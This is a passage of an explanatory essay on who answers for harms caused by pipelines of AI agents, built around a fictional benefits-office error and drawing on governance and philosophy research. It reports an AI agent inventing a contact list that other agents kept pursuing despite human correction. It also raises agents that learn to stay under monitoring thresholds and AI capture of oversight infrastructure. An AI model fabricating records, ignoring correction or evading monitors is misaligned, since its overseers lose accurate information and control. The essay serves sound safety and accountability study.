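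They also recommend recording what each agent inferred from the messages it received. In the benefits office, the record of the Matcher's handoff to the Assessor could contain four entries:

- **Output:** 1,000 a month undeclared, from version 2 of the Matcher.
- **Origin:** the employer's annual total of 12,000, divided by 12.
- **Interpretation:** actual earnings in each month from May to December, according to the Assessor's specification.
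- **Contact:** the official in charge of this connection.

Anyone who compares the origin with the interpretation can see the mistake without knowing how either component works inside.

In 2025, four language-model agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. Reid and colleagues argue that a label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight rather than a test result.

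If several companies keep their own logs, investigators must be able to combine them. Reid and colleagues recommend a common system of identities and a shared log that reveals any tampering. Each company cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions, and the others can verify the signature. The signature commits the company to its version of events but doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened.

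*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what an AI agent would need in order to account for its own work. It adopts a three-phase model in which one party gives information, a second party questions the first, and the second then reaches a judgement. To prepare, the agent must record the relevant facts for each decision, the options it considered, its choice and the reasons for it, and the result. Few people could analyse the whole record, so the agent should select what bears on the question and then answer follow-up questions, including what it would have done under different rules.

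In a fictional example, a robot delivers supplies to an earthquake zone hours late because its map did not show an obstacle. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot's account shows that a rule allowed such requests only if the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. No robot had broken a rule, but the operator now knows which rule to change. The operator also postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so that they can fly more often. When several drones fail, a supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a technician.

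Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda rather than a tested system, and they leave open how much an agent should record. Reid and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it follows, so the office should check an agent's stated reasons against the logged inputs and outputs. Even an agent that explains its actions perfectly can't pay a refund, so Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which people will answer for which parts of a system.

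### One party for every leftover duty

Contracts never cover everything. Neither do wills, so lawyers add a residuary clause, which gives one heir whatever the will doesn't mention. The benefits office could adopt a similar rule that makes its head responsible for any duty concerning the pipeline that no contract assigns, until someone with the necessary authority accepts it in writing. She would then have been responsible for finding out whether claimants' earnings were steady, limiting the total number of errors and making sure someone asked for payslips, even though nobody had listed these tasks.

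Many companies already name one person to answer for each task. Cranefield and Oren describe the RACI chart, a management tool that can list several people as responsible for doing a task but only one as accountable for it. The accountable person is the one who can say yes or no. The leftover rule covers the tasks that nobody thought to list in the chart.

Suppliers could exploit the rule by promising less. The Matcher's supplier might refuse to guarantee that the component labels averages, leaving the office to find them itself. Before signing, the head therefore needs to know what each supplier won't promise, and she must be free to buy elsewhere.

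Singapore's guidance also makes the organisation that deploys agents deal with such gaps. The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to clarify in their contracts which obligations fall on outside companies. If gaps remain, it advises them to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

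Within the organisation, IMDA suggests that leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. It also recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, which it says include sending communications. By that standard, a caseworker would approve each demand before it went out. IMDA warns that people who approve many requests may stop reading them, and suggests tracking how often they reject or change what an agent proposes.

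Companies have described how they apply the framework. At PwC Singapore, three agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, an internal AI team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve the text. Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent handle about 60% of its internal IT requests alone, requires an engineer's approval for another 30% and keeps the agent away from the riskiest 10%. These cases show that organisations can divide the duties in practice, but not that fewer things go wrong as a result. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, and PwC's account includes no results.

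The leftover rule also needs someone with authority over the whole pipeline. The benefits office has that authority because it can replace any supplier. If several organisations connect their agents as equals, they have to name the party in a shared agreement. When agents meet on the open internet without common rules, nobody can appoint one.

### Tests of the whole pipeline

Whoever holds the leftover duties needs to know what the pipeline does as a whole. Testing it on the three claimants with the same annual total would have been enough to expose the averaging error. Testers would have to choose cases that reflect how claimants actually earn, and work out the right answers from payslips instead of the pipeline's own data.

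Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and gradually making the tests more realistic. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a missing component, a late reply or a corrupted output, and see whether the system stops them from spreading. For example, the office could label an annual total as monthly and check whether a demand still goes out. Such tests can't cover everything, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added agent, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Reid and colleagues consider the difference between test conditions and real use an unsolved problem.

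Kästner and colleagues recommend a safe default for conflicts that nobody foresaw. When components of a self-driving car output different target speeds, the car can use the lowest. The benefits office could hold back any demand if two figures differ or one has no label. This would delay some valid demands, so the head has to decide how much delay to accept.

The case for all these arrangements rests mostly on past failures and on reasoning about what would have prevented them. The office could also test its own safeguards directly. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the work that human reviewers approve and counting how many they catch. If the office added 100 wrong demands to the caseworkers' queue and they stopped only 30, it would know that their approval was weak protection. It could then withdraw the other 70 before any claimant received one.

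## Does an owner need an agent that integrates the components?

The head of the benefits office can own the pipeline, stop its letters and order her staff to investigate, but she doesn't follow individual cases. Each of the four components processes only its own input. A sceptic could object that nobody really owns the combined result, whatever her job description says. The objection rests on an argument in four steps:

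1. To answer for a result, someone must know about it and control it.
2. Knowing and controlling a pipeline's aggregate result takes a view of the whole pipeline.
3. Only an integrating agent, which also has a goal for the pipeline and can settle conflicts between its components, has such a view.
4. A pipeline without an integrating agent therefore has no true owner.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But "answer for" can mean deserving blame for a harm, owing compensation for it, or being able to correct its cause, and these require different amounts of knowledge and control.

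### What it takes to answer

An organisation can owe compensation for a harm that nobody in it foresaw or understood. The English hospital authority had to pay for its patient's injured hand although nobody could say which doctor or nurse had been careless. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) lists the records that investigators would need to assign responsibility among AI agents, including the reasons for each action and the limits of each agent's authority. He notes that strict liability can be established without either of these, because it is enough to show what the system did and what harm followed.

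Blame also requires that someone could have found out how the components fitted together and acted on it, and had good reason to. It doesn't require that anyone actually saw the whole. The official who approved the launch, for example, never saw it but should have asked how the components fitted together.

The argument is most convincing about correction, since nobody can repair a fault without some knowledge of it and some control over its cause. But the knowledge and control required are limited. To stop the letters, the head needs only a few confirmed mistakes and the authority to switch off the Collector. To repair the pipeline, someone must discover that the Matcher outputs an average and the Assessor treats it as actual earnings. That requires examining only two components and the connection between them, and the head can send a technician to do this when needed.

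### How an organisation can be responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose theorem shows that a group of consistent voters can contradict itself, think that some organisations are responsible agents over and above their members. They propose three conditions for holding a group responsible:

- **Normative significance:** the group faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
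- **Judgmental capacity:** it has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge its options morally.
- **Relevant control:** it has the control it needs to choose between them.

The benefits office meets all three conditions. It can bill a claimant or first ask for her payslips. It has the four specifications on file and employs people who can understand them, and it can stop the letters. The second condition requires access to evidence, which the office had even while nobody used it.

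The pipeline does not meet these conditions. The Collector's language model could probably explain why it is wrong to bill someone who owes nothing, but it has no evidence about this claimant's earnings and no control over the amount. The Matcher affects the amount but can't make moral judgements. Even if the four components between them had every ability on the list, the pipeline might still be unable to use those abilities together.

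List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* uses the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show why it can matter to hold an organisation itself responsible. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry sank in the English Channel. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom and had terrible safety procedures, yet no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the disaster. List thinks that treating the company as a responsible agent might have closed this gap in responsibility.

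The ferry case is also a strong counterexample to the argument for an integrating agent. If an organisation were responsible only for what someone in it saw as a whole, the most disorganised companies would have the best excuse, even though failing to give anyone an overview is part of what they did wrong.

Recognising the organisation's responsibility doesn't clear its members. List holds people responsible for what a group or an AI system does only insofar as they had a relevant role in it, such as carrying out the action knowingly and willingly, authorising it, or designing the system. When the Collector sends letters automatically, nobody at the office carries out the action in this sense, but the head authorises it, and the suppliers and technicians designed the system. So a search for the person who "sent the bill" could find nobody, even though several people are responsible for authorising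 the action or designing the system.

### Reasoning as a whole

List and Pettit's work on the discursive dilemma seems to support the case for an integrating agent. A system like the one with three voting components can reliably avoid contradictions only if it bases some of its answers on its other answers, instead of settling each question by its own vote count. List adds that a group can then hold views that none of its members share, as when the committee imposed a pay cut that every member opposed.

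A fixed procedure can keep the components' answers consistent without anyone seeing them all and reasoning about them together. If the components vote only on when the payment fell and whether it was earnings, a line of code can derive whether the claimant owes money. The code has no knowledge of benefits, no goal for the pipeline and no ability to reconsider its rule, yet the system no longer contradicts itself on these three questions. List's account of group agents is compatible with this. He calls them a special case of artificial intelligence whose "hardware" is social, so a group's rules can do part of its reasoning.

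A person must still choose the rule, because a different rule can reverse the verdict. The head can do this once, before the launch, then write the decision down and answer for it. Integration of this kind doesn't need an agent that watches every case.

The procedure keeps the answers consistent with one another but doesn't check whether they are true. If two components misclassify a loan from a relative as earnings, the code will derive a debt without any contradiction.

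### When components form an agent of their own

Components may also start acting like a single agent even if nobody put an integrating agent in charge. List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. For example, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some will go to the kitchen. Cooperation alone doesn't create a new agent, since workers on strike can achieve something together while each remains an individual with their own aims.

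Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond turned a similar idea into a mathematical test. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats a group as a collective agent if a description of the group as one rational agent with a goal predicts what it does. The prediction must also hold after someone changes how the members behave. Let V stand for the variables in a detailed model of the group and V* for those in a simpler model with one collective agent. For each permitted change y to the members,

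P(τ(V) after change y) = P*(V* after change ω(y)).

Here τ translates detailed outcomes into the simpler model's terms, and ω does the same for changes. If the two sides agree, the simple model leaves out detail without giving wrong predictions.

Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither tries to maximise the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the pair can validly be described as a single reward-maximising agent. The benefits office could build something similar by accident. Suppose one component learns to predict which letters make people pay, and the Collector learns to write letters with high predicted payments. Together they could behave like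 an agent that maximises payments, including payments from people who owe nothing.

The same paper gives a condition that rules this out. Anything can count as maximising a score that never changes, so a "non-trivial" agent must behave differently in at least two situations. If none of the supposed agent's components adjusts how it works in response to changes elsewhere in the system, they do not together form a non-trivial agent. The proof also assumes that the simpler model preserves all the information on which the supposed agent acts, and that someone could produce every setting of the simpler model by changing the detailed one.

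The four components would satisfy the main condition as long as nobody retrains or adjusts them. The Matcher divides by twelve regardless of the wording the Collector uses. The pipeline has no hidden goal for an investigator to find. Retraining the components would remove this assurance, but it wouldn't prove that an agent had emerged.

Jørgensen and colleagues also used the idea to measure how closely groups resemble agents. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. As a baseline, they predicted that nothing would change.

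| How each country decides | Error when treated as an agent | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country behaves much like a single agent under either of the first two voting rules, even though no citizen sees the whole country or decides for it. With a random dictator, the prediction is worse than the baseline, perhaps partly because the researchers' neural network had trouble learning how individual preferences translate into a country's goal. The researchers kept the simulation simple and present it as a proof of concept, so the figures are weak evidence about real countries or AI systems.

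Passing this test wouldn't make a pipeline fit to own its results. The test measures whether attributing a goal to a group helps to predict its behaviour, so a school of fish evading a predator could pass. It doesn't measure whether the group can understand a moral reason or pay a refund. If the office found that its pipeline behaved like an agent that maximises payments, it would have a new danger to deal with and would still need an owner for the results.

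List is more open than most to making AI systems themselves responsible. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made it capable of moral agency or someone has agreed to take over the liability. He would exempt simpler systems from this rule because he regards them as advanced tools, and the Matcher is surely one of those. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer of liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. The benefits office's access to the evidence and control over the letters provide such grounds, so its responsibility doesn't depend on finding an agent among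 the components.

### What a manager has to know

A firm is routinely responsible for work that no single person in it fully understands. Drexler argues that organisations that divide knowledge and labour among specialists already have abilities beyond those of any individual. A company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers, but he sees little benefit in merging their daily work. Coordinating them is a separate task with "only limited overlap" with the knowledge each of them uses.

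If Drexler is right, the head doesn't need to know how the Reader recognises handwriting or why the Collector chose a particular phrase. His example from machine learning is a translation system in which a managing component sends fragments of sentences to a few specialists out of thousands. The specialists started with the same design and specialised during training. The managing component had to learn which specialists to use, and the specialists processed the fragments.

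He suggests that a large collection of AI services could find the right service for a task in a similar way. A program would represent tasks and services as long lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, and choose a service near the task. This coordination needs no overall goal or central mind. But similarity is a poor guide to whether two services work together. The Matcher and the Assessor would probably be close together because both deal with monthly income, but they define it differently.

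The benefits case also shows that limited overlap can cause harm. The division by twelve is an internal detail of the Matcher's work, but everyone who uses its output needs to know it. A coordinator can ignore most of what happens inside the components but must still find the few facts that matter outside them. Drexler bases his view on how organisations and existing AI systems divide work, but he doesn't measure how often managers miss such facts.

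His point about opacity further weakens the case for a single integrator. He argues that one large system doing the whole job would still have to divide it into tasks internally, where outsiders couldn't see the division. A general agent handling the claimant's case might still turn an annual total into a monthly figure at one stage and treat that figure as actual earnings at another. There would then be no connection between the Matcher and the Assessor for the technicians to inspect.

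### The firm analogy

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the example of the firm to groups of narrower AI agents that combine their skills to produce general abilities, which they call "patchwork AGI". They acknowledge that tracing responsibility in such a group is difficult and that perhaps no single agent is fully responsible. But corporate law already holds a firm liable as one legal entity instead of dividing liability among its employees. They take this as a sign that the problem is tractable, provided that people create similar technical and legal structures for groups of agents.

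The analogy is good evidence that liability doesn't require a mind that understands everything, but it is a weaker guide to who should pay when AI agents from different owners work together. A firm can pay a judgment because it has assets and a legal identity, while a collection of agents has neither unless someone provides them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest substitutes. Every agent would have an unforgeable identifier tied to a verified legal owner, and would have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. The bond could go to the injured party if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Insurance would cover harms for which nobody can establish clear responsibility.

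Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish groups that resemble firms from those that resemble markets. In a firm-like group, agents act as a single unit. In a market, each participant follows its own incentives, and the result emerges from prices and trades. The distinction matters for the analogy because a market cannot be sued. If the office's four suppliers formed a joint company to sell the pipeline, that company could be held liable for it. If their components instead bought services from one another on an open exchange, there would be no firm to hold liable, and compensation would depend more on the bonds and insurance.

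An integrating agent may not exist in such a market. Tomašev and colleagues think general abilities could emerge without a central orchestrator, since agents might find each other directly and borrow or buy the skills they lack. People could also become components, doing narrow jobs for a system that sets the objectives itself. Under a rule that a system has an owner only if it has an integrating agent, nobody would have to answer for the most loosely organised systems.

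### Why an orchestrator may not integrate anything

An owner could add an orchestrator above the four components to decide whether to send a demand, but neither the orchestrator nor the components would be clearly responsible. Solozobov argues that an orchestrator has nominal authority and only limited insight into how its subordinate agents reason, while each subordinate controls its own work but lacks the wider context.

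Suppose the orchestrator asks the Matcher for the claimant's undeclared monthly income and receives the figure 1,000. The orchestrator has the authority to reject the figure but no reason to, because the answer doesn't show the division by twelve. It passes 1,000 to the Assessor and approves the demand, so the claimant still gets a bill for 4,000 even though the office has added a supervisor.

Better records would help. Solozobov wants each delegation to record the task and its constraints, what the subordinate was authorized to do, and which agent produced which part of the result. If the record read "average of an annual total", the orchestrator could see the problem. But an orchestrator can't force a commercial supplier to reveal how its model works. So if an office rents its components, its orchestrator may have complete formal authority but still be unable to get the information it needs.

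### A narrow check with the power to halt

Integration may itself be a bounded task. Suppose the office adds a fifth component, the Checker, whose only rule is to hold back any demand unless the records are compatible with exactly one debt. The claimant's annual total is compatible with any debt from 0 to 6,000, so the Checker holds back the demand and prompts a caseworker to obtain her payslips. If an employer has reported actual monthly earnings, the records are compatible with only one debt and the demand can go out.

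The Checker doesn't know how the other components work, has no goal of recovering money, and can't decide how to treat a difficult case, so it is not an integrating agent by the argument's definition. It would still have prevented the false demand, because controlling this part of the result took knowledge of what the records could prove and the power to stop one letter.

Financial markets use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Tomašev and colleagues propose them for groups of AI agents. Automatic monitors would watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions and respond in stages, from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Activity would resume only after an analysis of the problem. A circuit breaker can work without diagnosing the problem because it gives others time to do so.

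Three objections show what such a check can't do.

One objection is that the Checker is another hand. Suppose an employer accidentally reports the same wages twice. The records now give exactly one debt, but it is too high. The Checker lets the demand through, and its supplier can truthfully say that the Checker followed its rule. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes a check will replace an owner, but it doesn't show that the check is useless. The head approved the rule, so after the mistake she must explain why it didn't cover duplicate records. That question is much easier to investigate than who was responsible for the whole pipeline.

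Another objection is that a check can detect a conflict but not settle it. If three components' rankings form a circle among demanding the money, asking for payslips and dropping the case, the Checker can only stop and wait. Suppose it stops 4,000 cases a year and each takes a caseworker 15 minutes, which adds up to 1,000 hours. Someone must decide whether fewer wrong demands are worth that time, and the answer depends on what the office is for. The head can adopt a general policy, such as always asking for payslips in doubtful cases, but she can't use a consistency test to choose it.

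Stopping may also be dangerous or impossible. Engineers can hold a benefits letter for a week while they investigate, but they can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. When the pilots of Air France Flight 447 gave opposite commands, the conflict had to be resolved at once. Engineers must decide in advance which command has priority or make sure someone can see the whole situation and act. The argument for an integrating agent is much stronger for such systems, at least for correction.

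Large systems are also harder to halt, because an agent may already have passed work to others, and stopping it doesn't necessarily stop the process it started. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to track every delegated subtask for this reason. They also expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out their transactions, so they recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret.

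### The price of an AI integrator

The office could instead buy a general AI system, the Coordinator, and tell it to recover overpaid benefits fairly. It would read everything, remember earlier cases and overrule the components when their outputs conflicted. A capable Coordinator would probably notice that an annual total doesn't show monthly earnings. It might also notice the duplicate wage record, even without a rule about duplicates. This ability to handle unforeseen problems is an advantage over the Checker.

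But the Coordinator would bring back the unified agent that Drexler's design was meant to avoid. It would have a lasting goal, broad knowledge and authority over the whole pipeline, with the four components as its tools. If it misunderstood "fairly", the mistake could affect every claimant at once, and the Coordinator would have the means to keep pursuing the mistaken goal from case to case.

The Coordinator could also make decisions harder to reconstruct. Solozobov compared four kinds of decision system by how many of six types of evidence each produces because of its design. These types of evidence include the context of a decision, its logic and any human override.

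| Kind of system | Types of evidence available by design |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 |
| Machine learning with human review | 1 of 6 |
| Several AI agents under an orchestrator that divides up the work | 0 of 6 |

Solozobov based these ratings on his own analysis, not on measurements of working systems. Extra record-keeping can also supply some of the missing evidence. He expects his proposed records to make four of the six types of evidence partly available for AI agents, if all the agents cooperate. Even so, the ratings suggest that the office would give up something valuable by using a Coordinator that chose its own steps. Technicians could work out exactly how 12,000 became a debt of 4,000 because the Matcher and the Assessor follow fixed rules. They might not be able to trace the Coordinator's decisions as exactly.

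Central control also creates a target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI collective itself, could capture the central infrastructure meant to keep agents safe, then disable it or use it as a weapon. They are concerned with a future economy of highly capable agents, but the office faces a smaller version of the same risk, because anyone who could change the Coordinator's instructions would control every demand.

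Above all, the Coordinator wouldn't become the owner. It could correct mistakes, but it has no money of its own to pay the claimant, and on the usual view it can't deserve blame. The head would still have to answer for what the Coordinator did, and she would now have to understand one opaque system instead of four specifications. She could get much of the benefit at less risk by using a general model only before the launch, to read the specifications and list every assumption on which they disagree. The model would have no access to the letters, and her staff would decide what to change.

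### Deciding the benefits case

Without the Checker or any integrating agent, the claimant receives the demand for 4,000. The office owes her a correction and, if she has paid, a refund. The people who should have compared the specifications can be blamed, and the head can stop the letters as soon as she learns of the mistake. Someone can therefore answer in all three senses, but the claimant has to discover the fault.

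With the Checker, a caseworker asks for the claimant's payslips and finds that she owes nothing. A good Coordinator would probably lead to the same result, but the Checker is cheaper and narrower, so this case doesn't justify a permanent AI integrator.

The argument is partly right, depending on how broadly one reads "integrating agent". The office can have an owner without a single mind or AI system that sees everything all the time. But to correct faults, the head does need an organisation that can bring the relevant facts together, choose between competing aims and act in time, and a well-run office can be that organisation. If the components began to retrain on one another's output, rules written before the launch could go out of date without anyone changing them. She would then need more integration, including staff who kept examining the pipeline as a whole.
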